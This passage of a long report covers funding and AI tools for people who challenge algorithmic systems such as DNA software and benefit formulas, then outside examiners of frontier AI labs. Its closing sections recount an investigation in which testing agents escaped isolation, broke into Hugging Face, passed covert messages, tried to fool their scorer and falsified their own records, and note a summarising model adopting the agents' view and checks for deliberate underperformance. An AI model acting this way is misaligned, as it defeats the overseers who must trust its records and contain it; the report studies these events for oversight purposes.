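The federal fee statute behind most of these suits covers lawyers' fees but generally not those of expert witnesses. A challenger who wins because a statistician found the fault may therefore still have to pay the statistician. A criminal defendant who wins normally recovers nothing.

### Law firms, investors and crowds

Large law firms sometimes join a case for free, and may also pay for experts. The Legal Services Corporation's *LSC awards $4.15M for pro bono legal services across 18 states* announced grants to 20 organisations for recruiting volunteers, an average of about $208,000 each. But a firm's lawyers can't take a case against one of its own clients, and the biggest firms represent many technology companies.

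Political pressure can also affect which cases law firms take. In 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several large firms, partly because of their clients and their free legal work. Nine firms made deals with his administration, promising a total of about $940 million of free work on agreed causes. Four others sued, and trial judges struck down the orders against them. Even so, a partner deciding whether to help sue a federal agency now has to consider the risk of a similar order.

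Commercial litigation funders pay a claimant's costs in return for a share of any damages. A court order that stops the use of a benefit formula, or a ruling that keeps a DNA result from a jury, produces no damages to share. Funders are more likely to back a group with large financial losses, such as the branch managers in the Horizon litigation, whose legal and funding costs consumed most of their £57.75 million settlement. They might also back a strong wrongful-arrest claim against a large vendor.

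Crowdfunding has helped at least one important challenge. Ed Bridges raised money from the public to contest South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, and won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. He was a sympathetic claimant whom police had scanned while he was shopping and at a protest. Someone accused of murder would have a harder time raising money, and GoFundMe bars campaigns for the legal defence of people accused of violent crimes.

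### One office pays and every defendant benefits

None of these sources deals well with a finding that would help many people a little. Suppose a thorough test of a DNA program costs $200,000 and saves each later defence team $1,000 in expert fees. New York's laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases. If one defender's office handled 50 of them, the sums would be:

$$50 \times \$1{,}000 = \$50{,}000 \;<\; \$200{,}000 \;<\; \$1{,}350{,}000 = 1{,}350 \times \$1{,}000$$

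The office would lose $150,000 by paying for the test, while defendants as a group would gain $1.15 million. If every case contributed equally, the cost would be $148 each. But each office does better by waiting for another to pay, so perhaps nobody does. Economists call this the free-rider problem. (The savings here are invented, and they leave out the value of avoiding a wrongful conviction, which would make the test more worthwhile still.)

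A donor could pay for the test, but other defendants might not be able to use the result. In the New York case, the judge at first barred the defence from discussing FST's code. STRmix's defence licence covers a single case. Vendors also release new versions, and prosecutors can then say that the old findings no longer apply. Before paying for a code review, a funder should find out whether the reviewer may publish the findings.

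### What Humanity AI has funded

Foundations are well placed to pay for shared work, since they don't answer to one client or county. The largest recent commitment comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the coalition promised $500 million over five years in 2025 to give people a stake in AI's future.

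The coalition's first pooled grants, in 2026, gave $8 million to 12 organisations, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, for policy research, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which published the review of benefit-algorithm lawsuits by Brown and colleagues. Another $3 million went to a project led by Data & Society that will hold discussions in libraries about how communities can have a say in AI. None of the named recipients is a public defender or legal aid office.

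In September 2026 the coalition opened applications for another $10 million, in grants of $75,000 to $1 million. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) welcomes audits and efforts to challenge AI that communities don't want, but only in education, work and the economy, or the arts and humanities, not in policing or disability benefits. The lead applicant must be a registered charity, which would normally rule out a county defender's office. Projects that are mainly research, as a code review might be, are also ineligible.

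The member foundations may still support challengers. The first grants used less than 2% of the promised $500 million, and the members also give money separately, as Ford has done by co-funding technology fellowships. But a donor can spend a lot on "AI accountability" without paying for anyone to examine the evidence against a defendant.

For comparison, $500,000 would pay a technologist earning $150,000 a year for a little over three years, not counting benefits, or buy about 900 hours from a forensic expert who charges $550 an hour.

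### Test cases

Some funders support lawsuits that could change the law for many people. The Digital Freedom Fund, which funds digital-rights litigation in Europe, has made 164 grants worth €5.5 million since 2018, according to *DFF funds 16 new legal actions for digital rights* (Vink, 2026). In June 2026 it chose 16 of 86 applications and divided €500,000 among them. One grant supports a case at the European Court of Human Rights about facial recognition at public assemblies. Another went to the Institute for Human Rights Skopje, which is contesting police profiling in North Macedonia.

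Such funding helped end SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to identify people who might commit welfare or tax fraud. Digital Freedom Fund's *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025) describes the February 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague that SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021, in another case the fund supported, Poland's Supreme Court ordered the justice minister to release details of an algorithm that assigned judges to cases.

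A deployer can also concede before a judge rules. The UK Home Office stopped using an algorithm for sorting visa applications after two organisations filed a claim that it discriminated by nationality. This helped applicants immediately but set no precedent for other claimants. A funder can't prevent a case from ending this way, because the lawyer's duty is to her client.

The fund had recorded 221 "outcomes" by the end of 2024, of which 179 met its own standard of evidence. An outcome can be a court victory or a closer relationship between organisations, and 44% of the 179 concerned law or policy. The fund also counts gains from lost cases. For example, a British tribunal refused to reopen Open Rights Group's complaint about online advertising, but the privacy regulator acknowledged that the complaint had shaped its plans. That is a real gain, but counting outcomes this broadly means the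 fund will seldom have to report a failure. The figures also don't show which cases would have gone ahead without the fund's money.

Work after a victory gets less money than litigation. By the end of 2024, the fund had approved about €3.3 million for litigation and one grant of €15,774 for work after a case had ended. It began offering such support regularly in 2024. This stage may deserve more, since Arkansas readopted its home-care tool within months of losing in court.

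Its litigation grants are also modest, averaging about €44,000 since 2020. A grant of that size would have covered only a small part of the ACLU's work in Idaho, so an organisation that wins one usually needs other money.

### Shared tools and research

Donors can instead pay for things that many lawyers will use, such as a code review or a *brief bank* (a searchable collection of legal arguments). This comes closest to solving the free-rider problem, because the donor pays once and no office has to wait for another. It fails if the material goes out of date or if lawyers copy it without adapting it to their case, as in *Miles*. Although upkeep is harder to publicize than a new website, a funder should therefore budget for updates and for someone who can adapt the material.

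The Digital Freedom Fund seems to be shifting its grants towards research before litigation. Such research accounted for about a third of its grants up to 2024, and for nine of the 16 in June 2026. One of the nine went to Civio, a Spanish foundation, to investigate hidden automated decisions in social services. Civio had already won a Supreme Court ruling in 2025 that gave it access to the source code of a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity.

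### Training

Training costs little per person and reaches lawyers who might otherwise overlook the software in a case file. Funders can also report large numbers of lawyers trained, whether or not any cases change as a result. The benefit is lost if the lawyers leave, or if they recognise a problem but have no time or expert to pursue it. Training alone is a poor choice for overloaded offices, but it makes the other two strategies more useful, because a lawyer can't use a published code review unless she notices that it applies to her client.

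If a tool is already in wide use, donors should probably pay for independent testing first and back a test case afterwards, when the lawyers have an expert's analysis to rely on, as they did in *Pickett*. But if an agency is about to adopt a new tool without proper notice, donors should fund lawyers first, because lawyers can act on the paperwork alone.

### Can donors cut off a challenger?

A government that pays for challenges to its own decisions may try to limit them. Congress barred federally funded legal aid lawyers from arguing that a welfare law was invalid, even when a client's benefits depended on it, until the Supreme Court struck down the restriction in 2001. In 2018 Legal Aid of Arkansas, which receives federal money, joined two other nonprofits in suing the federal health secretary over work requirements for Medicaid. Kevin De Liban told Nonprofit Quarterly that more than 18,000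 people had lost coverage before a judge threw out the rules in March 2019. Federally funded groups can therefore bring such suits, but the annual fight over the budget gives legal aid directors a reason to be careful.

Foundations can change what they fund. The Ford Foundation gave the Digital Freedom Fund $200,000 for two years, ending in August 2026. The fund's priorities have changed too. Digital-rights groups received about 60% of its money between 2018 and 2020, but only four of its 25 grants in 2024. More money now goes to groups that represent migrants, prisoners, Roma people and others whom these systems affect. There are good reasons for that change, but a specialist organisation that had planned around the earlier grants would have had to find money elsewhere.

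Since 2025, an outside panel drawn from the wider community has chosen the fund's grants. This makes it harder for staff or a large donor to steer money away from an awkward case. But the field is small, so panel members probably know many of the applicants.

### Money from AI companies

Some of the new money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, is giving $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic.

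Critics worry less about funders giving direct orders than about what recipients choose not to do. A nonprofit that hopes for another grant may avoid suing the donor, or may look for uses of AI when its clients need someone to contest one. The OpenAI Foundation's programme is for organisations "exploring how AI can help communities", which isn't the same as helping people dispute a decision. The foundation also announced $50 million with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use advanced AI in public services. A legal aid office that accepts the OpenAI Foundation's money could later have a client harmed by one of those systems.

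Many challengers have a fairly strong case for accepting such money. OpenAI doesn't make STRmix or TrueAllele, so its foundation has no obvious interest in how a defender attacks them. Its grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's products or none. Humanity AI, by contrast, gives priority to projects that use open models over closed ones. Refusing the money would also leave some offices with no technical help.

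Public defenders show that an opponent's money need not control a challenger. The state pays them to oppose its own prosecutors, and they do so because the Constitution guarantees their clients a lawyer and professional rules require loyalty to the client. A nonprofit's lawyers owe their clients the same loyalty once they take a case, but nothing obliges the nonprofit to take a case against its donor. (Frontier labs that pay their own auditors raise a similar problem.)

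A donor can reduce the risk by paying the whole grant in advance and leaving the choice of cases to others. Humanity AI plans to pay early where it can, for projects of up to three years. A recipient that already has its money can criticise the donor without losing that grant, though it may still worry about the next one. The recipient is safer if it also has other donors and publishes how much each gives.

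## Do AI tools narrow the gap?

A legal aid office that can't afford a technologist can usually afford a basic subscription to an AI model. Current models read long documents, write and check software, and explain statistics to beginners, which covers much of what a lawyer would otherwise pay an expert to do. But they help with some parts of a challenger's work far more than others:

| Task | What a current AI tool can do | What still limits the challenger |
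|---|---|---|
| Sorting discovery | Transcribe recordings, find key moments, remove duplicates | Confidentiality, and not knowing what the tool missed |
| Reading technical reports | Explain a likelihood ratio or a validation study | The laboratory may not have supplied the study |
| Reviewing code | Read a whole program and list suspicious steps | The vendor may refuse access or forbid AI tools |
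| Re-running an analysis | Write the scripts and run thousands of comparisons | A licence for the program, and the case data |
| Preparing cross-examination | Suggest questions and likely answers | The lawyer has to follow up unexpected answers herself |
| Testifying | Help a human witness prepare | Only a person can take the oath and answer questions |

### Sorting discovery

Public defenders most want help with the evidence that prosecutors send them. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues at Princeton interviewed 16 current or former public defenders, six of whom now teach law, and one investigator. They first published the study in October 2025 and continued interviewing until March 2026. They wrote personally to more than 150 lawyers, but few agreed to take part, so those who did may have had stronger views about AI than their colleagues.

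Sixteen of the 17 were eager to use AI to make sense of discovery, though ten had never used it at work. One of the 17 had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Eight wanted a tool that could find a particular moment in a recording, such as when an officer reads a suspect his rights.

By May 2025, more than 70 public defence agencies were using JusticeText, which transcribes recordings and flags legally important events, according to Sonday (2025). In one of the article's examples, an investigator in Nevada reviewed nearly 19 hours of body-camera video in two hours. The example appears to come from the company, and someone who spends two hours on 19 hours of video can't know what the software missed. If the tool overlooked a single crucial minute, a spot check of a random tenth of the footage would find it only about one time in ten. Still, defenders often can't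 get through all the material themselves, so a flawed search is better than none if the lawyer remembers that it may have missed something.

Jenia Turner, a law professor, surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers and found that they use AI cautiously, mostly where they see little risk or can check the result. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026), Turner warns that a defence lawyer who misses favourable evidence by trusting AI too much may violate the client's right to effective counsel.

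### Keeping client files private

Confidentiality was the main concern of everyone Cheong and colleagues interviewed. Many AI tools send files to outside servers, where they might be subpoenaed. Tools that promise more privacy tend to cost more, and one private lawyer who takes public defence cases couldn't afford even Westlaw, a standard legal database.

Prosecutors sometimes add their own restriction. Two participants said that prosecutors would hand over unredacted bank records, or warrants that name informants, only if the defence agreed not to put them into an AI system. Such an agreement rules out even automatic transcription.

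Cheong and colleagues recommend open models that an office can run on its own computers. They say that capable models now run on ordinary laptops and that sorting evidence doesn't require the most advanced model. The office would still need someone to set up and maintain the system. An agreement that bans all AI would presumably ban a local model too.

New Jersey's public defender runs an AI search engine inside the state's own computer system. Stammbach and Henderson (2026), who built it with the office, describe it in *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*. It finds relevant passages in thousands of the office's appeal briefs and hundreds of other internal documents. It returns text the office already uses, so it can't invent a case. It also makes a departing lawyer's work easier for successors to find. Jennifer Sellitti, the state's public defender, says in the article that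 lawyers have more time for clients, but the article includes no measurements.

A small office can also build its own tool. According to Thomson Reuters, Lone Star Legal Aid, in Texas, built a research assistant that cites its sources. The project took 300 staff hours and about $2,000 a year for infrastructure.

### Reading reports and code

A defender who receives a DNA report can ask a model what the number of contributors means, or which part of a validation study covers samples like her client's. One participant in the Princeton study said that a defender has to become a "mini-expert" in any science that matters to a case but rarely has time. A model can make that learning much faster.

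AI can also mislead the lawyer who uses it. Nine of the 17 participants found AI output unhelpful or unreliable, mostly in legal research. One said that commercial research tools cited real cases for principles that those cases did not support. Some of these complaints concern tools from early 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. But lawyers still submit mistakes. By April 2026, one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated citations, involving 509 lawyers and 803 people who represented themselves. Anyone can look up a citation, but a lawyer who asks AI to explain a DNA mixture because she doesn't understand it will find it much harder to spot a wrong explanation.

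Code review has changed more than any other task. Mark Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's code no longer holds. Suppose that each of its 170,000 lines contains about 12 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and that a provider charges $10 per million tokens. One complete reading would then cost:

$$170{,}000 \times 12 \times \frac{\$10}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$20$$

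A proper review would cost more, because the model would have to reread sections and write and run tests. But even if it cost 100 times as much, the model's share of the work would come to about $2,000, which is within the usual federal limit for an expert with prior approval.

An AI model should be good at finding faults like the undisclosed function in New York's FST. It could compare the code with the published method and list every step the publications leave out. Many of those steps would be harmless, so someone would have to test their effects, as Matthews and colleagues did. A model can also write and run that test if it has the program and suitable DNA mixtures.

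The terms of access may prevent the defence from using AI to read the code. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics offered access on an isolated computer, where the defence could not have used an AI service. A defence lawyer negotiating access today should ask to run a local model on the isolated computer. Otherwise she may win the right to inspect the code but have to read it without AI.

Benefit formulas are often easier to test. A legal aid office with a published formula, like Missouri's, could have a model turn it into a small program, then enter its clients' answers and see which answers caused them to lose care. The office wouldn't need a vendor's permission, though it should check several cases by hand. Showing that the formula predicts need poorly would still require the data behind it.

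### What no document mentions

A model that reads every file in a case might flag the name of a DNA program that a lawyer would have missed. It can't find a facial recognition search that police left out of every document. At best, it might show that the police report doesn't explain how officers got a suspect's name, which would give the lawyer a reason to ask.

An AI model can also help people who contest AI systems ask for the right records. The defence in *Miles* could have used one to learn what each item on its copied list might reveal about that particular search. But judges also look for expert support, as they did in *Pickett*, and no request can produce records that nobody kept.

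### What trials have found

The first field study of AI in legal aid gave every participant paid AI tools for a month or two, so it couldn't compare people who had AI with people who didn't. The researchers randomly chose some participants for extra help, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, according to Legal Services Corporation's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid*. Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap* puts the share who reported a positive effect at 88% with the extra help and 62% without it. These figures reflect users' own impressions of tools that are now old.

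Another trial, described in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, found that a chatbot that explained the rules of programmes such as Medicaid raised the accuracy of benefits caseworkers' answers by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, however, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time without continued support. Both studies suggest that an office that buys an AI tool still needs someone to help its staff use it. The shared support centres that already advise lawyers would be well suited to this job.

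*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers a task closer to a challenger's work. Courts enter default judgments against people who don't respond to a lawsuit, often over a debt. In a randomised trial, an AI assistant that highlighted and cited relevant passages made reviewers faster and more accurate. The researchers believe theirs may be the first study of people using AI on a legal task to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy.

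AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI raised law students' productivity by 38% to 140% on five of six tasks. Students using a tool that drew on legal sources fabricated about as little as students without AI, but o1-preview, a reasoning model that is now long out of date, introduced new fabrications.

None of these trials involved DNA software or a disputed benefit formula. They also measured effects on the people using the tools, not on their clients. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant (2026) mapped 45 tools in British administrative, civil and family justice and found public evaluations of only a small minority. She found no British study of how AI affected the people whose cases it helped to handle.

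### Experts who can't explain their tools

An expert can use AI to prepare her evidence, but a judge will expect her to explain what she did. In *In re Weber* (2024), a case in the Saratoga County Surrogate's Court in New York, a man claimed that his aunt had mismanaged his trust by keeping a house in the Bahamas. His damages expert, Charles Ranson, had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. Ranson couldn't remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it reached an answer.

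Judge Jonathan Schopf tested Copilot himself by asking it, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but Schopf thought any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that judges should first hold a hearing on whether specialists generally accept the method. He contrasted Copilot with TrueAllele, the DNA software in *People v. Wakefield*. New York's highest court had accepted TrueAllele after a full hearing on its formulas and the published research.

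*Weber* is a weak test of AI evidence, because Schopf had already rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons. Ranson had started from the wrong year and ignored the house's eventual sale price of $485,000. He had also skipped the standard analysis because going through about 216 investment statements would have cost too much. A current model could probably extract the figures from those statements, and an expert could check a sample by hand and show the judge every step. That method would be much easier to defend than asking a chatbot to confirm a total.

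A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, objects to a special rule for AI and treats *Weber* as an application of experts' ordinary duty to explain their methods. *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a Delaware patent case, supports that view because it didn't involve a chatbot. NuVasive's damages expert relied on a score from Derwent, a patent-data service, and admitted that he didn't know how its proprietary algorithm worked. Judge Richard Andrews excluded his opinion because the score couldn't be tested without that knowledge, according to Panitch Schwarze's *Experts Must Understand Their Sources of Supporting Information*. Derwent's software had also apparently named the wrong owner for one of the patents.

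A defender could cite *NuVasive* against a laboratory analyst who can't explain a vendor's program. The prosecutor would reply, as in *Anderson*, that validation studies let people test a program without knowing its code.

A challenger's expert can avoid Ranson's problem by having the model write an ordinary script to do the calculation. She can read the script, give it to the other side, and run it again and normally get the same answer. She should also save her prompts and check every reference. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) warns that fabricated sources can get an expert's opinion excluded. AI can cut the hours a defence pays for, but the defence still has to find a qualified person who understands the work well enough to survive cross-examination.

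### Does the weaker side gain more?

There is a good argument that cheap analysis helps challengers most. Suppose a code review costs $50,000 and AI cuts this to $2,500. A vendor that could already afford a review saves $47,500, while a defender with $3,000 can now get a review she couldn't afford before. She may also need to find only one serious fault, whereas the vendor has to defend the whole program.

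But the vendor can spend its savings on 19 more reviews. Each extra review of the same program will find less, so money should matter little when the dispute is about a narrow question, such as whether a benefit formula leaves out a medical condition. Money matters more when each side can keep producing new studies and rebuttals. A vendor can also test its program privately, on data the defence never sees, and fix or explain faults before anyone asks about them.

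Prosecutors are already using AI for much the same tasks as defenders. In Salt Lake County, they use it to search body-camera footage and do legal research, according to KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*. Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026) reports that both groups use AI in Ventura County, California. Prosecutors generally have more to spend on it. A Santa Cruz County defence leader quoted by JusticeText says California's prosecutors have over $1 billion more than its public defenders.

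Legal aid offices adopted AI early. In May 2025, 74% of the organisations in a survey of 112 legal aid professionals used it, about double the rate in the wider profession, according to Legal Services Corporation's *Why is Legal Aid Embracing AI Faster than Other Legal Professionals?*. That lead has probably shrunk or disappeared. The share of Texas lawyers who use AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). Law360's survey *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of law-firm lawyers used it at least weekly. The comparable figure for legal aid professionals in 2025 was 40%, according to Everlaw, a legal software company that helped run the legal aid survey.

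AI tools probably narrow the gap where both sides can see the same material, such as a published formula or a large collection of body-camera video. Where the deployer controls the code and data, the tools may widen it, because only the deployer can use them fully. Judges could reduce that advantage at little cost by letting the defence use a secure local model on any evidence that prosecutors are allowed to process with AI.

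## What expertise and access do outside examiners of frontier AI have?

Outside examiners of frontier labs are often AI researchers, and some have worked at labs, so their main problem is access. The lab owns the model, the records of the model's behavior and most of the computing power needed to study them, so an examiner sees only what the lab chooses to share or is legally required to hand over.

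### The examiners and their resources

METR, a nonprofit in California, tests whether AI models could act dangerously without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, runs similar tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency that reviewed DNA mixture software. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models.

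| Examiner | Money or staff | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Takes no payment from labs for its assessments, but accepts free use of their models | Agreement with each lab |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Mostly voluntary agreements |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Mostly voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not testing models | Legal power to demand documents and evaluate models |

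The budgets and staff numbers are a year or two old, and the gap has probably widened since then because the labs' spending has grown so fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that pay for AI researchers ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a star at a leading company. At $30 million each, the British institute's whole 2025 budget would have hired about three people. Most lab researchers earn far less than the top figure, and some good ones accept a pay cut to work on safety. Still, an examiner who trains a promising researcher may soon lose her to a lab.

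The labs also use much more AI in their own work. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents in mid-August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. By October the figure was $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Over 230 working days, that rate comes to:

$$230 \times \$2{,}400 = \$552{,}000$$

Giving 20 outside researchers the same amount would cost about $11 million a year, more than CAISI's predecessor received in total in 2024. OpenAI's figure is based on list prices, and OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models. Outside examiners have to pay the list price unless the lab gives them free credits.

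### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an examiner can learn | What she still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the released model | That it can do a certain task | That it can't do a task it refused or failed |
| Querying it without safeguards | What it can do when no filter blocks it | Whether it is holding back |
| Reading its reasoning | Whether it appears to be cheating or holding back | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
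| Retraining it or inspecting its internals | Whether a hidden ability emerges | What it did in the lab's own work |
| Reading internal records | What it did outside planned tests, and how often | Whether the lab supplied every relevant record |
| Interviewing staff | How the lab produced the records and whether it followed its own rules | Anything staff don't know or won't say |
| Searching the lab's systems | Whether records are missing | Anything nobody recorded |

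METR's tests of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, show what the middle rows add. A model's answers alone don't show whether it failed a dangerous task because it was unable to do it or because it failed on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Such answers rest only on the lab's word, but a lab takes a risk by giving false ones in writing.

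Internal records matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to break out of its test environment once in 100,000 runs. An examiner who runs it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

A lab that runs the same model ten million times should have about 100 examples in its records, though it may not have noticed them.

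Pre-release tests can also miss models that a lab never plans to release. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that a prototype of that kind was mainly responsible. The AI Act lets the EU AI Office evaluate a model through its source code and impose large fines, but even the office might have had trouble examining this prototype, because the act largely exempts research on models that a company hasn't put on the market.

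### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the others and from the internet. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face told it.

According to The Decoder, METR had just called for labs to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers who would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training had produced them. At the end of July, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the result. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how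 to control AI models that may not be trustworthy.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI turned off safety filters that had been blocking their analysis and gave them free use of its models during the visits. This use was worth about $400,000, or about $22,000 per investigator per day, nine times what OpenAI's median researcher used in October.

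#### What they found

About 1,200 agents had discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a server meant for installing software, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that couldn't be completed as instructed, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. (ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs.) Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the code that would prove success on any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the code dishonestly, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

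The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face concluded from its own investigation that the intruders were after the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. This matters for preventing another attack, because the agents already had the answers and better protection for answer keys wouldn't have stopped them.

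The investigators also found that agents had learned to falsify their own records by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. At least 7% of the transcripts contained such falsification. All of it was small in scale and easy to spot, but more skilful tampering might have left no trace.

#### What they could not check

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. The agreed period ended on 13 July because, OpenAI said, the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. This cut-off makes sense for a study of one attack, but it excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which was arguably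 more alarming.

The investigators could not query the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could read what the model had done, but couldn't change the instructions or remove the impossible tasks to see whether it would behave better.

The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that they had the transcripts of the agents behind well over 95% of the message traffic. This was a good check for accidental gaps, but it would not reveal messages missing from both the transcripts and the message data. OpenAI had also copied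 the messages only after agents gained administrator access to the servers that held them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

Outsiders with strong technical knowledge can still misread a lab's records. The investigators saw the word "PHASEONE" throughout the messages and assumed it was a stage of a project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that directed hundreds of others.

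Nobody could have read all the material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, the 1,300 transcripts contained about two billion words, and one person reading full time would need about 65 years. So the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change sound harmless. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the summary, it suggested that the summary might have overstated how serious this was, since other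 agents had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that Sol lied to them, though they found no sign of it. Using another company's model to check a sample of the transcripts would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its own model's reasoning.

#### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the prototype was trained and used. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but the statement is a useful safeguard because the investigators could have refused to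 make it.

METR needs good relationships with labs, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. A judge would want to know if a defence expert similarly depended on the prosecution's goodwill to get her next case.

### Why labs limit access

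A lab's reasoning transcripts could help competitors train similar models, and details of an unreleased model may reveal expensive research. Records of a cyberattack contain working methods for breaking into systems, and may name other companies with unfixed weaknesses. Every additional person with access to a powerful model is another possible source of a leak. Staff who answer an examiner's questions have less time to fix the problem, which matters when the company's own investigation is still under way, as OpenAI's was.

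These are good reasons to control what an examiner publishes or takes away, but weaker reasons to control what she sees. OpenAI let the investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning at its offices but limited how much they could quote. Courts use protective orders to handle source code similarly. Commercial secrecy also doesn't justify preventing an examiner from assessing whether safeguards worked, since she could report her conclusion without describing them in detail.

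Another reason for labs to limit outside examiners' access, which they are less likely to state publicly, is that anything an examiner finds may end up in a lawsuit. Less than three months after METR published its figure of about 700 attacking agents, the same number appeared in California's complaint against OpenAI. The state may have got the number elsewhere, but a company lawyer would still notice that the two match.

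### The audits now arriving

Six companies have agreed to regular outside checks of their safety work. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December the White House set the first deadline, giving each company until the end of the month to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

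Oddly, each company will choose its auditor before settling the standards for the auditor to check, because the companies' standards for internal controls are not due until January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company has only four weeks to choose, about as long as METR's investigators took to examine one incident at one company.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers can't lawfully opt out of these audits, as they could leave a voluntary accord if they disliked the findings.

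#### Who is qualified?

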